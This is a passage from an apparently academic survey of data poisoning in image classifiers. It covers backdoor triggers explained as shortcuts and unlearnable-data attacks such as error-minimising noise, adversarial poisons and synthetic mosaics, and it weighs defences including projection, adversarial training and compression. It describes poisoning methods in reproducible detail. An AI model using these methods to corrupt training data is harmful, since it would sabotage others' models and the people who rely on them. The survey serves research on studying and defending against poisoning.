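The attacker needs on the order of $(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ poisoned examples. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the attacker tolerates on triggered inputs, $\delta$ is the probability that the attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is the largest number of points that $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of a large training set.

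A linear example shows where the spare capacity comes from. Let the clean inputs be $(x_1, 0)$, with $x_1$ between −5 and 5, and let the true label be the sign of $x_1$. The trigger adds 1 to the second coordinate. The classifier $\text{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ labels every clean input correctly and every triggered input positive. The trigger uses the dimension that the clean data leave unused. More generally, if the data occupy $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d - s$. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker need not know where the clean data lie. Suppose instead that the clean data fill a disc around the origin, the boundary must pass through the origin, and triggered inputs must stay inside the disc. Any change to the boundary then changes how some clean inputs are classified, so the capacity is zero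 and no backdoor is possible.

This theorem is about what a learner can fit, so it does little to explain which features training favours. It assumes that the attacker supplies enough poisoned examples that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ could fit them all without also responding to the trigger on new inputs. Deep networks can memorise far more than 500 images, and Manoj and Blum acknowledge that VC-dimension arguments do not explain how such networks generalise. The theorem therefore does not explain why a real network learns the patch when it could memorise the images. A bias towards features that many examples share could explain this.

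A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once, and real networks can hold several. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, poisoned training sets with up to ten kinds of trigger. When the triggers together covered 10% of CIFAR-10, most kept high success rates, but at 0.2% the rates varied widely. Some triggers overwrote others, and when the researchers added them in sequence, one could activate another's backdoor. Four detection methods had some success when every trigger targeted the same class but performed poorly otherwise. None of the four removal methods fully eliminated any of the ten triggers.

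A classifier can learn several triggers despite gradient starvation if different triggers mark different images. Each trigger is then the only easy way to fit its own images, so learning one does not remove the pressure to learn the others.

### Traces inside the network

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, looked for a common sign of shortcuts in the way neurons become active together. They recorded each neuron's activity over many inputs and defined the distance between two neurons as $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their activities. Using a method called persistent homology, they linked all neurons closer than some threshold and gradually raised the threshold. Loops of linked neurons appear at one threshold and disappear at a higher one, and the difference is the loop's persistence. They take highly persistent loops as a sign that inputs follow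 an unusually direct path through the network.

Researchers trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 and another 70 for each of eight backdoor attacks. The five most persistent loops had an average persistence of 0.099 in the clean networks. The averages for the attacks ranged from 0.108 for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, to 0.195 for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. Yet WaNet succeeded on 98.6% of triggered images, so a backdoor can be highly effective while barely changing the persistence of these loops.

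The comparison also has a likely confound. The clean networks reached 91.5% accuracy on clean test images, while networks poisoned by three of the attacks reached 93.5% to 94.4%. Poisoning should not improve accuracy, so the training settings probably differed, which may also have affected the loops.

The same researchers tested six kinds of unlearnable data, again with 70 networks for each. In ResNet-18, the average persistence of all loops was 0.022 after training on clean data and 0.028 to 0.044 after training on unlearnable data. In DenseNet-121, another image network, four of the six kinds gave lower persistence than clean data. High persistence is therefore not a general sign of a shortcut, even for attacks that make both networks fail.

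The results were more consistent when the researchers measured how far a network's whole pattern of loops differed from a clean network's. In DenseNet-121, this distance rose from 2.2 to 4.8 across the six kinds of data, while the accuracy they could recover by retraining the last layer fell from 72% to 33%. They also found more persistent loops in biased classifiers of celebrity portraits than in versions trained to reduce gender bias, for all ten attributes they tested. These findings are correlational, because the researchers did not alter the loops to see whether the networks' behaviour changed.

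### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else tended to make the trained network classify it as a cat. Someone who saw only this dataset could not tell whether an attacker had added the hats or the cats had worn them in the original photographs. A method that flagged the hats would also have to flag natural features with the same relation to the labels.

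Every defence must therefore assume something about the attack or the data. Some assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones. Each can fail when an attacker violates its assumption.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of models trained on exactly $k$ examples with feature $\phi$, measured on held-out examples with that feature. The output is a margin, which is higher when the model favours the given label more strongly. The strength is the gain from one more example,

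$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose $p$ training examples contain the trigger. The assumption is that, at a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of them, $s(\alpha p)$ for the trigger exceeds its value for any other feature that appears in $p$ examples by some fixed amount. This is close to claiming that the trigger is easy to fit, with ease measured in examples rather than training time.

They illustrated the measure with an experiment nearly the same as the 500-image case. They put a red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 images, relabeled those images as a single class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so the number of poisoned training images varied between models. As that number rose, the margin on held-out poisoned images rose too, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

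Their argument for the assumption is partly mathematical. An effective trigger must raise $g_\phi$ from a low value at $k = 0$ to a high one at $k = p$, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. This does not show that the strength is large at $\alpha p$, or that no natural feature is stronger. On the second point, they reply that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to look for the weaker trigger.

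They checked the assumption in eight settings by ranking training images by estimated strength. In seven, the ranking separated poisoned from clean images with scores of 97 to 99.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the remaining setting, a dirty-label attack with 5% poisoning, the score was 61. Models trained on half of the data had already learned that trigger so thoroughly that more poisoned images added nothing, so its measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% instead raised the score to 99.3. A trigger's measured strength therefore depends on how many examples the models have already seen.

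Removing the suspect images before training tests cause better than unlearning them afterwards. For another dirty-label attack with 5% poisoning, Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training images and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 10.7% to 83.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. The attack's effect depends on the examples that link the trigger to the label, as the shortcut explanation requires.

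If triggers are ordinary features, some backdoors should exist without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite a similar result for deer antlers in CIFAR-10. These examples support the view that an attack cannot be detected from the data alone, but they are poor examples of shortcuts, because the designers wanted the network to detect tennis balls in that class and antlers are part of a deer.

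*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor in unpoisoned models, including a small patch that works on a downloaded image classifier. Such patches are less obviously part of the target class. However, a search for patches that change a trained model's output might find adversarial perturbations as well as cues that the model learned from correlations in its data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) identifies objects that already appear with other classes in ImageNet and can serve as triggers. The images are natural, but the researchers still have to change some labels to create the backdoor.

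### Clean accuracy and displacement

One objection to calling triggers shortcuts is that the network still recognises clean images. Unlike a classifier that has learned grass instead of cows, a network with a backdoor may have learned everything it should have. The unchanged margins on clean images support this objection. Heavy poisoning does reduce clean accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 89.1% to an average of 83.6% across ten attacks with 10% poisoning in experiments by Li, Koren and colleagues. But part of that loss may come from having fewer correctly labelled examples, and the loss is too small to suggest that the network abandoned the intended features.

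This objection does not apply to the narrower account of backdoors, in which the trigger overrides the intended features only in inputs that contain it. In the linear example, $\text{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ relies entirely on the intended feature $x_1$ when the input is clean. When the trigger is present, $x_1$ still contributes to the score but cannot change its sign. Attack success rates near 100% on images from many classes suggest that deep networks behave similarly.

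In clean-label attacks, the trigger and the intended features compete during training only on the images that carry the trigger. The intended features remain useful for classifying the other images in the class. An attacker who marked every image in every class would remove this reason to learn the intended features.

### Triggers as reliable predictors

The other objection is that a trigger remains predictive. If test images carry the patch and the attacker's labels, as in the poisoned part of the training set, the network classifies almost all of them correctly. Its answers are wrong only when judged by the labels the designer would give, so the trigger is a shortcut only relative to the designer's purpose.

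*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines every shortcut relative to the intended task. The designer wants the network to classify a picture of a frog as a frog even when it contains the trigger patch, so relying on the patch gives the wrong label for that task.

The objection does show that whether something is a shortcut doesn't depend on the training process alone. The same survey counts watermarking, in which developers deliberately plant a correlation to mark a model as their own, as a benign shortcut. A developer could add the same patch to the same 500 images as an attacker and get the same network. Only the attacker's victim would call the result a failure, but the network would have learned the patch for the same reason in both cases.

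## Perturbed training data that classifiers cannot learn from

Unlearnable datasets usually have a perturbation on every training image, so the classifier sees no clean images that it could fit only by learning the intended features. In most of the experiments below, the perturbation changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Three objectives

The most direct method writes the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Each training image $x_i$ gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, and the attacker looks for

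$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f^*(x),y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad f^*\in\arg\min_f \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The problem is bi-level, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. The inner one trains the victim on perturbed images, and the outer one measures the resulting loss on clean images. Solving the problem exactly would require differentiating through a whole training run at every step, so researchers approximate the solution. Yu and colleagues describe two such attacks. DeepConfuse alternates between training a substitute classifier for a few steps and updating a second network that generates the perturbations. NTGA uses the neural tangent kernel to estimate how a very wide network would train.

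The method in *Unlearnable Examples*, error-minimising noise, replaces the maximisation with another minimisation:

$$\min_f \sum_i \min_{\delta_i}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The researchers trained a substitute network for a few steps, changed the perturbations to lower its loss further, and repeated both steps until the network made almost no errors. They reasoned that a network has nothing to learn from an image whose loss is already close to zero. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed version of CIFAR-10 classified 19.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.8% after ordinary training. When all images in a class shared one perturbation, it classified 16.4% correctly.

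Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite. They trained a network on clean images, fixed its weights, and perturbed each training image to raise that network's loss, as in an ordinary adversarial attack. In a targeted variant, they lowered the loss for a wrong label instead, giving each class its own wrong label. New ResNet-18 networks trained on the untargeted images, with the correct labels, reached 6.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

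### Why opposite objectives have the same effect

A linear classifier shows how raising and lowering the loss can both produce a shortcut. Let $w_j$ be its weights for class $j$ and $p_j$ the probability it gives to that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\ell = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_y.$$

Lowering the loss moves the image roughly towards $w_y$, and raising it moves the image the other way. In both cases the direction depends on the image only through the probabilities $p_j$, so images in one class tend to get similar perturbations that differ from those in other classes. A new network starts with no association between these patterns and the classes, so it can learn to associate "dog" with a pattern pointing away from "dog" as easily as with one pointing towards it. The argument is only suggestive for deep networks, because their gradients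 vary more from image to image.

Results from Fowl and colleagues fit this account. The networks they trained on perturbed images classified 99.99% of those images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations, so the networks had learned something other than how to recognise the objects. When the researchers had pushed dog images towards "cat", the trained network classified clean cats as dogs. The perturbations on the dogs apparently contained features that real cat pictures also contain, which would make them non-robust features.

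Relabelling the perturbed images supports this reading. A new network trained on them with the fixed network's labels scored 75.69% on clean test images, compared with 6.25% without relabelling. Those labels alone might have carried useful information, so the researchers also used the fixed network to label photographs of house numbers. A network trained on those photographs scored only about 30%.

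Under this attack, a clean cat image contains faint features that the network has learned to associate with "dog", so it is closer to the reversed input $y(1,-3)$ in the two-feature example than to an input that merely lacks the planted feature. This can explain accuracy below chance without assuming that the network failed to learn the intended features. Error-minimising noise leaves accuracy somewhat above chance, which fits a missing feature better.

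Perturbations that fool a trained network do not always spoil training. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack by Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, while their targeted attack lowered it to 1.5%. They suggest that the untargeted attack pushed images from many classes into a few wrong ones, so the perturbations did not distinguish the original labels well. If so, the weaker result follows from the first of the four claims, because a perturbation shared by many classes is a poor predictor of the original label.

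*Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. One attack combined recolouring, warping and added noise, and fooled four trained networks on 91% of images on average. A network trained on those images still ended at 80% accuracy. An attack with 250 steps of added noise fooled the same four networks about as often, but a network trained on its images ended at 8% accuracy.

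The number of steps may also explain why two of the studies disagree. *Unlearnable Examples* reported that error-maximising noise fails when every image gets its own perturbation, but it used 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues, who found the noise effective, used 250. In the tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, final accuracy was 62% with 10 steps and 12% with 100.

### Linearly separable perturbations

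Yu and colleagues looked for a property that all these attacks share. They gave each perturbation the label of its image and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. The table shows how well this classifier fitted the perturbations, alongside the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images.

| Attack | Linear fit to the perturbations | ResNet-18 accuracy on clean images |
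|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 28.77% |
| NTGA | 100.0% | 33.29% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 19.93% |
| Adversarial examples, untargeted | 91.5% | 6.25% |

A linear classifier also fit the targeted adversarial examples with 100% accuracy. It reached only 49.9% training accuracy on the clean images, so it could not memorise a dataset of this size. Perturbations made using networks with smooth tanh units instead of ReLU units gave accuracies of 92.7% to 100%, so the result did not depend on ReLU units.

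This was surprising for error-minimising noise, because *Unlearnable Examples* had attributed the effect of its shared class patterns to their correlation with the labels, but held that separate perturbations for each image had no such explicit correlation. The linear fit shows that even these separately optimised perturbations correlate with the labels, which is good evidence that the added feature predicts the training target.

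The separability result is weaker evidence about why the attacks work. All four attacks succeeded, so we cannot tell from them whether failed perturbations are less separable. Greater separability also did not correspond to more damage, since the attack with the least separable perturbations did the most.

### Synthetic patterns

Yu and colleagues then built separable perturbations directly, without optimising anything or using the images. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew points around it, one for each image. They stretched each coordinate of a point into a square patch, which turned the point into a coarse mosaic, and added a faint version of the mosaic to an image of that class. The mosaics vary within a class, but a linear model can use them to tell the classes apart.

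A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 13.54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.69% after training on clean data. The same method reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. VGG-11, an older convolutional network, kept the most accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 28.3%. Generating the patterns took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. The patterns don't depend on the images or on any trained network, so they cannot be disguised features of another class, and their link to the labels seems to be enough to lower accuracy.

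The patterns reduced accuracy only in the classes that carried them. With one class perturbed, the network recognised 2.7% of clean images in that class and 94.7% of those in the other nine. With five classes perturbed, the figures were 2.9% and 93.2%. Accuracy below chance makes sense because every training image in a perturbed class carried a pattern, so the absence of that pattern counts as evidence for some other class. In a face-recognition test with 50 perturbed identities among 10,575, accuracy was 13.6% for those 50 and over 80% for the rest.

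Leaving some images clean in every class gave a different result. When 80% of the images carried synthetic patterns, the network scored 86.3%, compared with 86.5% when trained on only the clean 20%. When 90% carried them, it scored 85.7%, compared with 82.6% when trained on only the clean 10%. The shortcut explanation accounts for this well. As with clean-label backdoors, training on the unmarked images still favors learning the intended features, and the perturbed images add little because the network can already fit them from the patterns. The attack keeps the perturbed images from being useful, but a network can still learn the same classes from other people's clean photographs.

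### What separability leaves out

Linear separability is not sufficient for an availability attack to succeed, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it is. In one of their own experiments, they generated separable noise at the full resolution of the images, without stretching coordinates into patches, and trained on the perturbed images with the usual random crops and flips. Test accuracy stayed high, so the attack failed.

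They suggest that patches help by giving the noise local correlation, which natural images also have. A more specific explanation involves the crops, which shift the picture by a few pixels. A mosaic of large patches looks much the same after such a shift, but fine noise no longer lines up with the positions a linear detector has learned. Noise that is separable when the attacker stores it may therefore be much less separable by the time it reaches the network. On this reading, the failure is consistent with the claim that the added feature must predict the target, as long as one measures prediction after augmentation.

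Separability is not necessary either, since at least one later attack works with perturbations that a linear model cannot separate.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found evidence that patches also affect how quickly a network learns a pattern. They gave all images in a class the same random pattern of coloured regions. With four regions, the network's accuracy on clean images never rose above 24.5% in 100 epochs. With a separate colour for every pixel, it rose to 66.6% before falling to 11.6%. A linear model could separate either set of patterns easily, because each class has one fixed pattern. The two sets differ in how well they suit a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels first.

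A single region covering the whole image did little damage, leaving accuracy at 74.8%. The method allows only eight colours for ten classes, so some classes must have shared a perturbation. Because the perturbation could not fully predict the label, this result is little evidence about ease of fitting.

Among 25 kinds of perturbation, those that brought the training loss below 0.5 sooner also led to lower peak accuracy on clean images. This supports the claim that an effective shortcut is easy to fit. However, the training loss also falls when a network learns the intended features, so it does not measure only how easily the network fits the shortcut.

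The 250-step adversarial attack fits that claim less well. Accuracy on clean images peaked at 57.3% around the eighth epoch and ended at 8.15%, so the network first learned something that worked on clean images and only later came to depend on the perturbations. Gradient starvation explains how an early feature can hold back a later one, but here the early feature didn't stop the network from learning the later one. Perhaps the network kept some of what it had first learned, but the faint features in clean images, which it now associated with the wrong classes, had more influence on its predictions. Somebody with a few clean images for validation could stop training at the peak and recover much of the accuracy.

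### Perturbations made with a linear classifier

If a perturbation only has to be easy for a linear model, an attacker should not need a deep network to design it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested this. They trained a linear classifier $h$ on clean images, fixed it, and chose each perturbation $\delta$ to minimise

$$\lambda\,\ell\big(h(\delta),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x-\delta)\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

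The first term makes the perturbation alone predict the label. The second term measures the difference between two probability distributions. It pushes $h$ towards giving every class the same probability on the altered image, to hide what a linear model could learn from the picture. The released image is $x-\delta$.

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the method lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Generating the CIFAR-10 perturbations took about 41 seconds. On the same equipment, error-minimising noise took 1,650 seconds and targeted adversarial examples about 40,000.

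Because of the subtraction, the planted pattern would count as evidence against the correct class under $h$. Deep networks trained on the images easily learned this negative relation, as the argument about opposite objectives suggests.

Liu and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. With only the label-predicting term, test accuracy was 13.1%, and with only the hiding term it was 90.7%. Adding a predictive feature therefore caused nearly all the drop in accuracy. Hiding the intended features could still work if done another way, because this term hides only what a linear classifier can detect, and a deep network can still use the shapes.

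In their most direct test of the shortcut explanation, they added perturbations from training images to randomly chosen clean test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label in 96.4% of cases, regardless of what the image showed, as the shortcut explanation predicts. Networks trained on NTGA data did so in 88% of cases. For the noise designed to resist adversarial training, the figure was only 18%, although that noise also ruined accuracy on clean images. Networks trained on it may respond to the noise only in combination with the image it was made for, which would not fit the idea that the noise acts as a separate added feature.

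Adversarial training tests the claim that reliance on the perturbation causes the damage. With an allowed perturbation of 8/255, adversarial training on the data from Liu and colleagues gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% on clean data, so it removed almost all the damage. Strong JPEG compression restored accuracy to 76.7%, but it is a less informative test because it partly erases the perturbation.

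### Whether the trained network becomes more linear

Liu and colleagues propose that unlearnable data work by making the trained network behave more like a linear model, which limits the features it can learn. They measured linearity with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Because the attack treats the network as linear near the image, they took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network.

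When an attack changed each colour value by 1/255, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.3% for networks trained on half clean and half perturbed data, and from 87.7% to 59.7% for networks trained on clean data only. The fall was 16.4 percentage points larger for the mixed data. With seven other kinds of unlearnable data, it was 9.6 to 25.4 points larger than with clean data only.

The result is consistent across attacks, but it does not establish linearity. For a linear score $w\cdot x$, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon\sum_k|w_k|$. A linear model with small weights therefore resists an attack that may fool a curved function with steep gradients. A network that has learned to use faint patterns should be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it is linear. Liu and colleagues found greater sensitivity in a network trained wholly on their perturbed data.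 The smallest singular value of the matrix relating changes in the input to changes in the output rose from 0.33 to 0.80 on average, and the largest from 69.0 to 72.8. A better test of linearity would measure how much the gradient changes between nearby points.

The proposed link to poor learning is also untested. The network trained on mixed data was more vulnerable to the attack, yet it classified 89.7% of clean images correctly, so it had still learned the intended features.

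For such mixtures, Liu and colleagues explain the good accuracy by the directions of the gradients. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is perturbed, and $L_c$ and $L_u$ are the average losses on the clean and perturbed parts, one small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the clean loss by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big].$$

When the two gradients are perpendicular, the first product is zero, and the perturbed images do not affect learning from the clean ones. The researchers assume that the gradients are perpendicular throughout training. When they measured the gradients during training on perturbed data, the two were nearly perpendicular by the tenth epoch for all eight attacks.

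The assumption fails badly earlier in training. For targeted adversarial examples, the cosine similarity between the gradients was 1.00 after one epoch and 0.94 after three, so training on the perturbed images changed the network in almost the same direction as training on clean images would have. This agrees with the early peak in accuracy that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw with adversarial perturbations. Later, once a network fits the perturbed images, the loss on them is near zero and their gradients are small, so the direction of those gradients matters little.

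## What classifiers still learn from unlearnable data

A network that classifies only 10% of clean images correctly may have failed to learn the intended features, or it may have learned them but still base its output on the planted pattern. Test accuracy doesn't show which, so researchers have examined what the inner layers of such networks respond to.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is a linear model. In a ResNet-18, the layers below it turn a picture into 512 numbers, and the last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) used this division to study what the lower layers learn separately from how the last layer uses it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 and saved a copy after every epoch. Then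 they froze the lower layers and fitted a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. On a network with random, untrained weights, a new last layer reached 36.0% accuracy.

The table gives the best retraining result over all epochs. It also shows the effect of two countermeasures, orthogonal projection and adversarial training.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | New last layer | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
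|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | – | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 24.6% | 39.6% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| Error-minimising, one per class | 14.5% | 34.1% | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Error-minimising, made to resist adversarial training | 26.9% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 87.1% |
| Adversarial examples, targeted | 8.0% | 70.0% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| NTGA | 40.8% | 57.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 58.7% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
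| Synthetic mosaics | 25.8% | 43.3% | 88.0% | 86.2% |
| Four coloured regions, one pattern per class | 10.3% | 48.1% | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.0% | 66.8% | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| One changed pixel per class | 15.4% | 47.7% | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| One pixel plus error-minimising | 20.1% | 39.0% | 39.4% | 12.2% |

Networks trained on data with error-minimising noise learned little that a new layer could use, since a new layer performed about as well on untrained weights. With targeted adversarial examples, the lower layers became more useful throughout training, even though clean accuracy fell below chance. Those networks had learned features that separate the classes but connected them to the wrong labels.

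The features that classifiers learn from unlearnable data need not be the intended ones. The relabelling experiment by Fowl and colleagues suggested that targeted perturbations carry non-robust features of another class, which a new last layer can connect to the right label without using the animals' shapes.

With random noise and autoregressive patterns, by contrast, the networks' features were most useful in the first few epochs and then deteriorated. Gradient starvation can explain why a network stops learning a feature, but not why it loses one. The reason may be weight decay, a penalty the researchers used that steadily shrinks the weights. Once the pattern has brought the loss close to zero, little remains to maintain the other features.

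The results also depend on the architecture. With autoregressive data, retraining beat the untrained baseline by 23 percentage points in ResNet-18 and by 1 point in VGG-16, but fell 8 points short in GoogLeNet. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, beat its baseline by at least 7 points on all eleven datasets. The third claim therefore holds in its strong form for some combinations of attack and network but not others.

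Sandoval-Segura and colleagues go further and say that every network had learned something useful, because retraining always gave a lower test loss than the untrained baseline. That baseline is too weak to support the claim. Its loss was 2.38, worse than the 2.30 of a model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. A lower loss may only mean that the new layer was less overconfident.

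They also warn that data owners cannot count on the protection. On all but the two datasets with a changed pixel, though, adversarial training recovered more accuracy than retraining the last layer, and it needs no clean images. Retraining the last layer is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for exploiting the data.

### Autoregressive perturbations

In an autoregressive pattern, each value is a fixed combination of its neighbours. A one-dimensional version is

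$$\delta_t = \beta_1\delta_{t-1} + \beta_2\delta_{t-2}.$$

All images in a class share the coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but each image has its own random starting values, so two perturbations in the same class can look different. If $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely, the average perturbation is zero in every class, so no class has a consistent shift that a linear detector could use. But a convolutional filter with weights $(1, -\beta_1, -\beta_2)$ outputs zero everywhere on the perturbations of that class and usually not on those of other classes.

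Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted linear models to perturbations alone, as Yu and colleagues had. The models reached 99.9% accuracy or more on other kinds of perturbation but only 39.6% on autoregressive ones, less than the 53.9% they reached on clean images. Since autoregressive perturbations reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%, an effective attack does not need linearly separable perturbations. A small two-layer convolutional network can still separate the patterns, so the researchers suggest that "simple" describes effective perturbations better than "linearly separable" does.

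Fitting the perturbations alone is also an incomplete test, because networks train on perturbed images. On those images, linear models reached 100% accuracy for error-minimising noise and synthetic mosaics, but 62.4% for targeted adversarial examples and 31.5% for NTGA. The perturbed images from the last two attacks are therefore not linearly separable, even though the perturbations alone are. A linear shortcut in these images cannot explain why networks fit them almost perfectly.

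### Removing the pattern

Interventions give better evidence of cause. If the network learns to classify clean images after an intervention removes the pattern, the pattern had been preventing it from doing so.

Orthogonal projection begins by training a linear classifier on the perturbed images. Its ten weight vectors, one per class, point in the pixel directions that it found most useful for predicting the label. The method then removes whatever part of each image lies in those directions:

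$$X_r = (I - QQ^{\top})X.$$

The columns of $X$ are the images, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the ten weight vectors. A deep network then trains on $X_r$.

When all images in a class had the same pattern, this treatment raised accuracy from 10–15% to 87–90%. Clean images gave 90.2% after the same treatment. Ten of the 3,072 dimensions had therefore caused nearly all the damage, which strongly supports the fourth claim.

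Projection recovered little or no accuracy on datasets made with targeted adversarial examples, autoregressive patterns or noise designed to resist adversarial training. The linear classifier's weights on these datasets looked much like its weights on clean data, so it had mostly learned features of the original images. Projection therefore left the added patterns in place, and its failure does not show whether they caused the low accuracy.

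The autoregressive result is also in dispute. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.7% after projection, compared with 13.0% in the earlier paper. The two papers' results roughly agree for the three other attacks both tested.

Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 84% and 87% for every attack except the two that change a single pixel. Those attacks change the pixel by far more than the 8/255 that the trainer allowed for, so adversarial training could not erase the cue, as the shortcut explanation predicts. Projection erased the cue in the simpler of the two attacks and restored accuracy to 87.9%. The other attack, which adds error-minimising noise to the changed pixel, defeated both methods.

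Zhu and colleagues varied the maximum size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. The unlearnable noise was at most 8/255 in most of these attacks. Training with perturbations of up to 2/255 gave 52.8% accuracy for error-minimising noise and 22.5% for adversarial examples, and raising the limit to 4/255 gave 84.3% and 88.1%. Noise made to resist adversarial training still held accuracy to 39.5% at 4/255, but the network reached 86.0% at 8/255. This recovery at larger limits is what one would expect if adversarial training works only when its perturbations can cancel the unlearnable noise.

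The paper's own noise, designed to make the network's features similar within each class, was harder to overcome. Accuracy was 45.6% at 6/255 and 70.6% at 8/255, where clean data gave 85.1%. This would be evidence against the fourth claim if the network had stopped using the pattern. But adversarial training only searches for a damaging change and may miss one that would cancel the pattern. Testing the trained network on clean images with another class's noise added would show whether it still relied on the noise.

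*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested simple compression, which takes little computation, against twelve attacks and found that it restored average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 82%. JPEG compression discards fine detail, while greyscale conversion discards differences between colour channels, and the better choice depends on the attack.

When Zhu and colleagues applied this defence to eight attacks, accuracy was between 80.8% and 83.1%, compared with 82.7% for clean images compressed the same way. Compression cannot add information about the objects, so the images must already have contained it, and something that compression removed had kept the network from learning it. Gentler JPEG compression left more of the damage from NTGA. The gap from clean data was 6.7 percentage points at quality 30 and 2.1 points at quality 6.

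Compression also removes detail that networks use, which is why clean accuracy falls. This makes it less specific than projection, and a recovery in accuracy does not show which discarded details acted as the shortcut.

### Changing what the network has to predict

Another intervention changes the training target but not the images. A pattern that predicts the class should harm learning only when the network is trained to predict the class.

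Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* with contrastive learning, which uses no labels. The network receives two altered versions of each image, such as different crops, and learns to represent them similarly. In SimCLR, the method in the figures below, it also learns to distinguish them from versions of other images. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the network's features.

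| Training images | Supervised training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 14.7% | 89.8% |
| Synthetic mosaics | 19.2% | 88.9% |
| Noise made against contrastive training | 92.9% | 47.8% |

A pattern shared by thousands of images in a class does little to tell those images apart, so it is not a shortcut for contrastive training. Noise made against contrastive training helps match two versions of one image but carries little information about the class, and supervised training on images with this noise went almost normally. The same data can therefore be unlearnable for one training target and learnable for another. These results support the first claim well, since they show that the added feature has to predict what the network is being trained to predict.

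Ren and colleagues then optimised perturbations for both supervised and contrastive training, adding a term that pulled perturbations of the same class together and pushed those of different classes apart. Accuracy was 10.7% with supervised training and 52.4% with contrastive training.

In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, to train networks to classify the scene, find key points, estimate depth and divide the image into regions, all at once. Existing perturbations barely reduced performance on any of these tasks.

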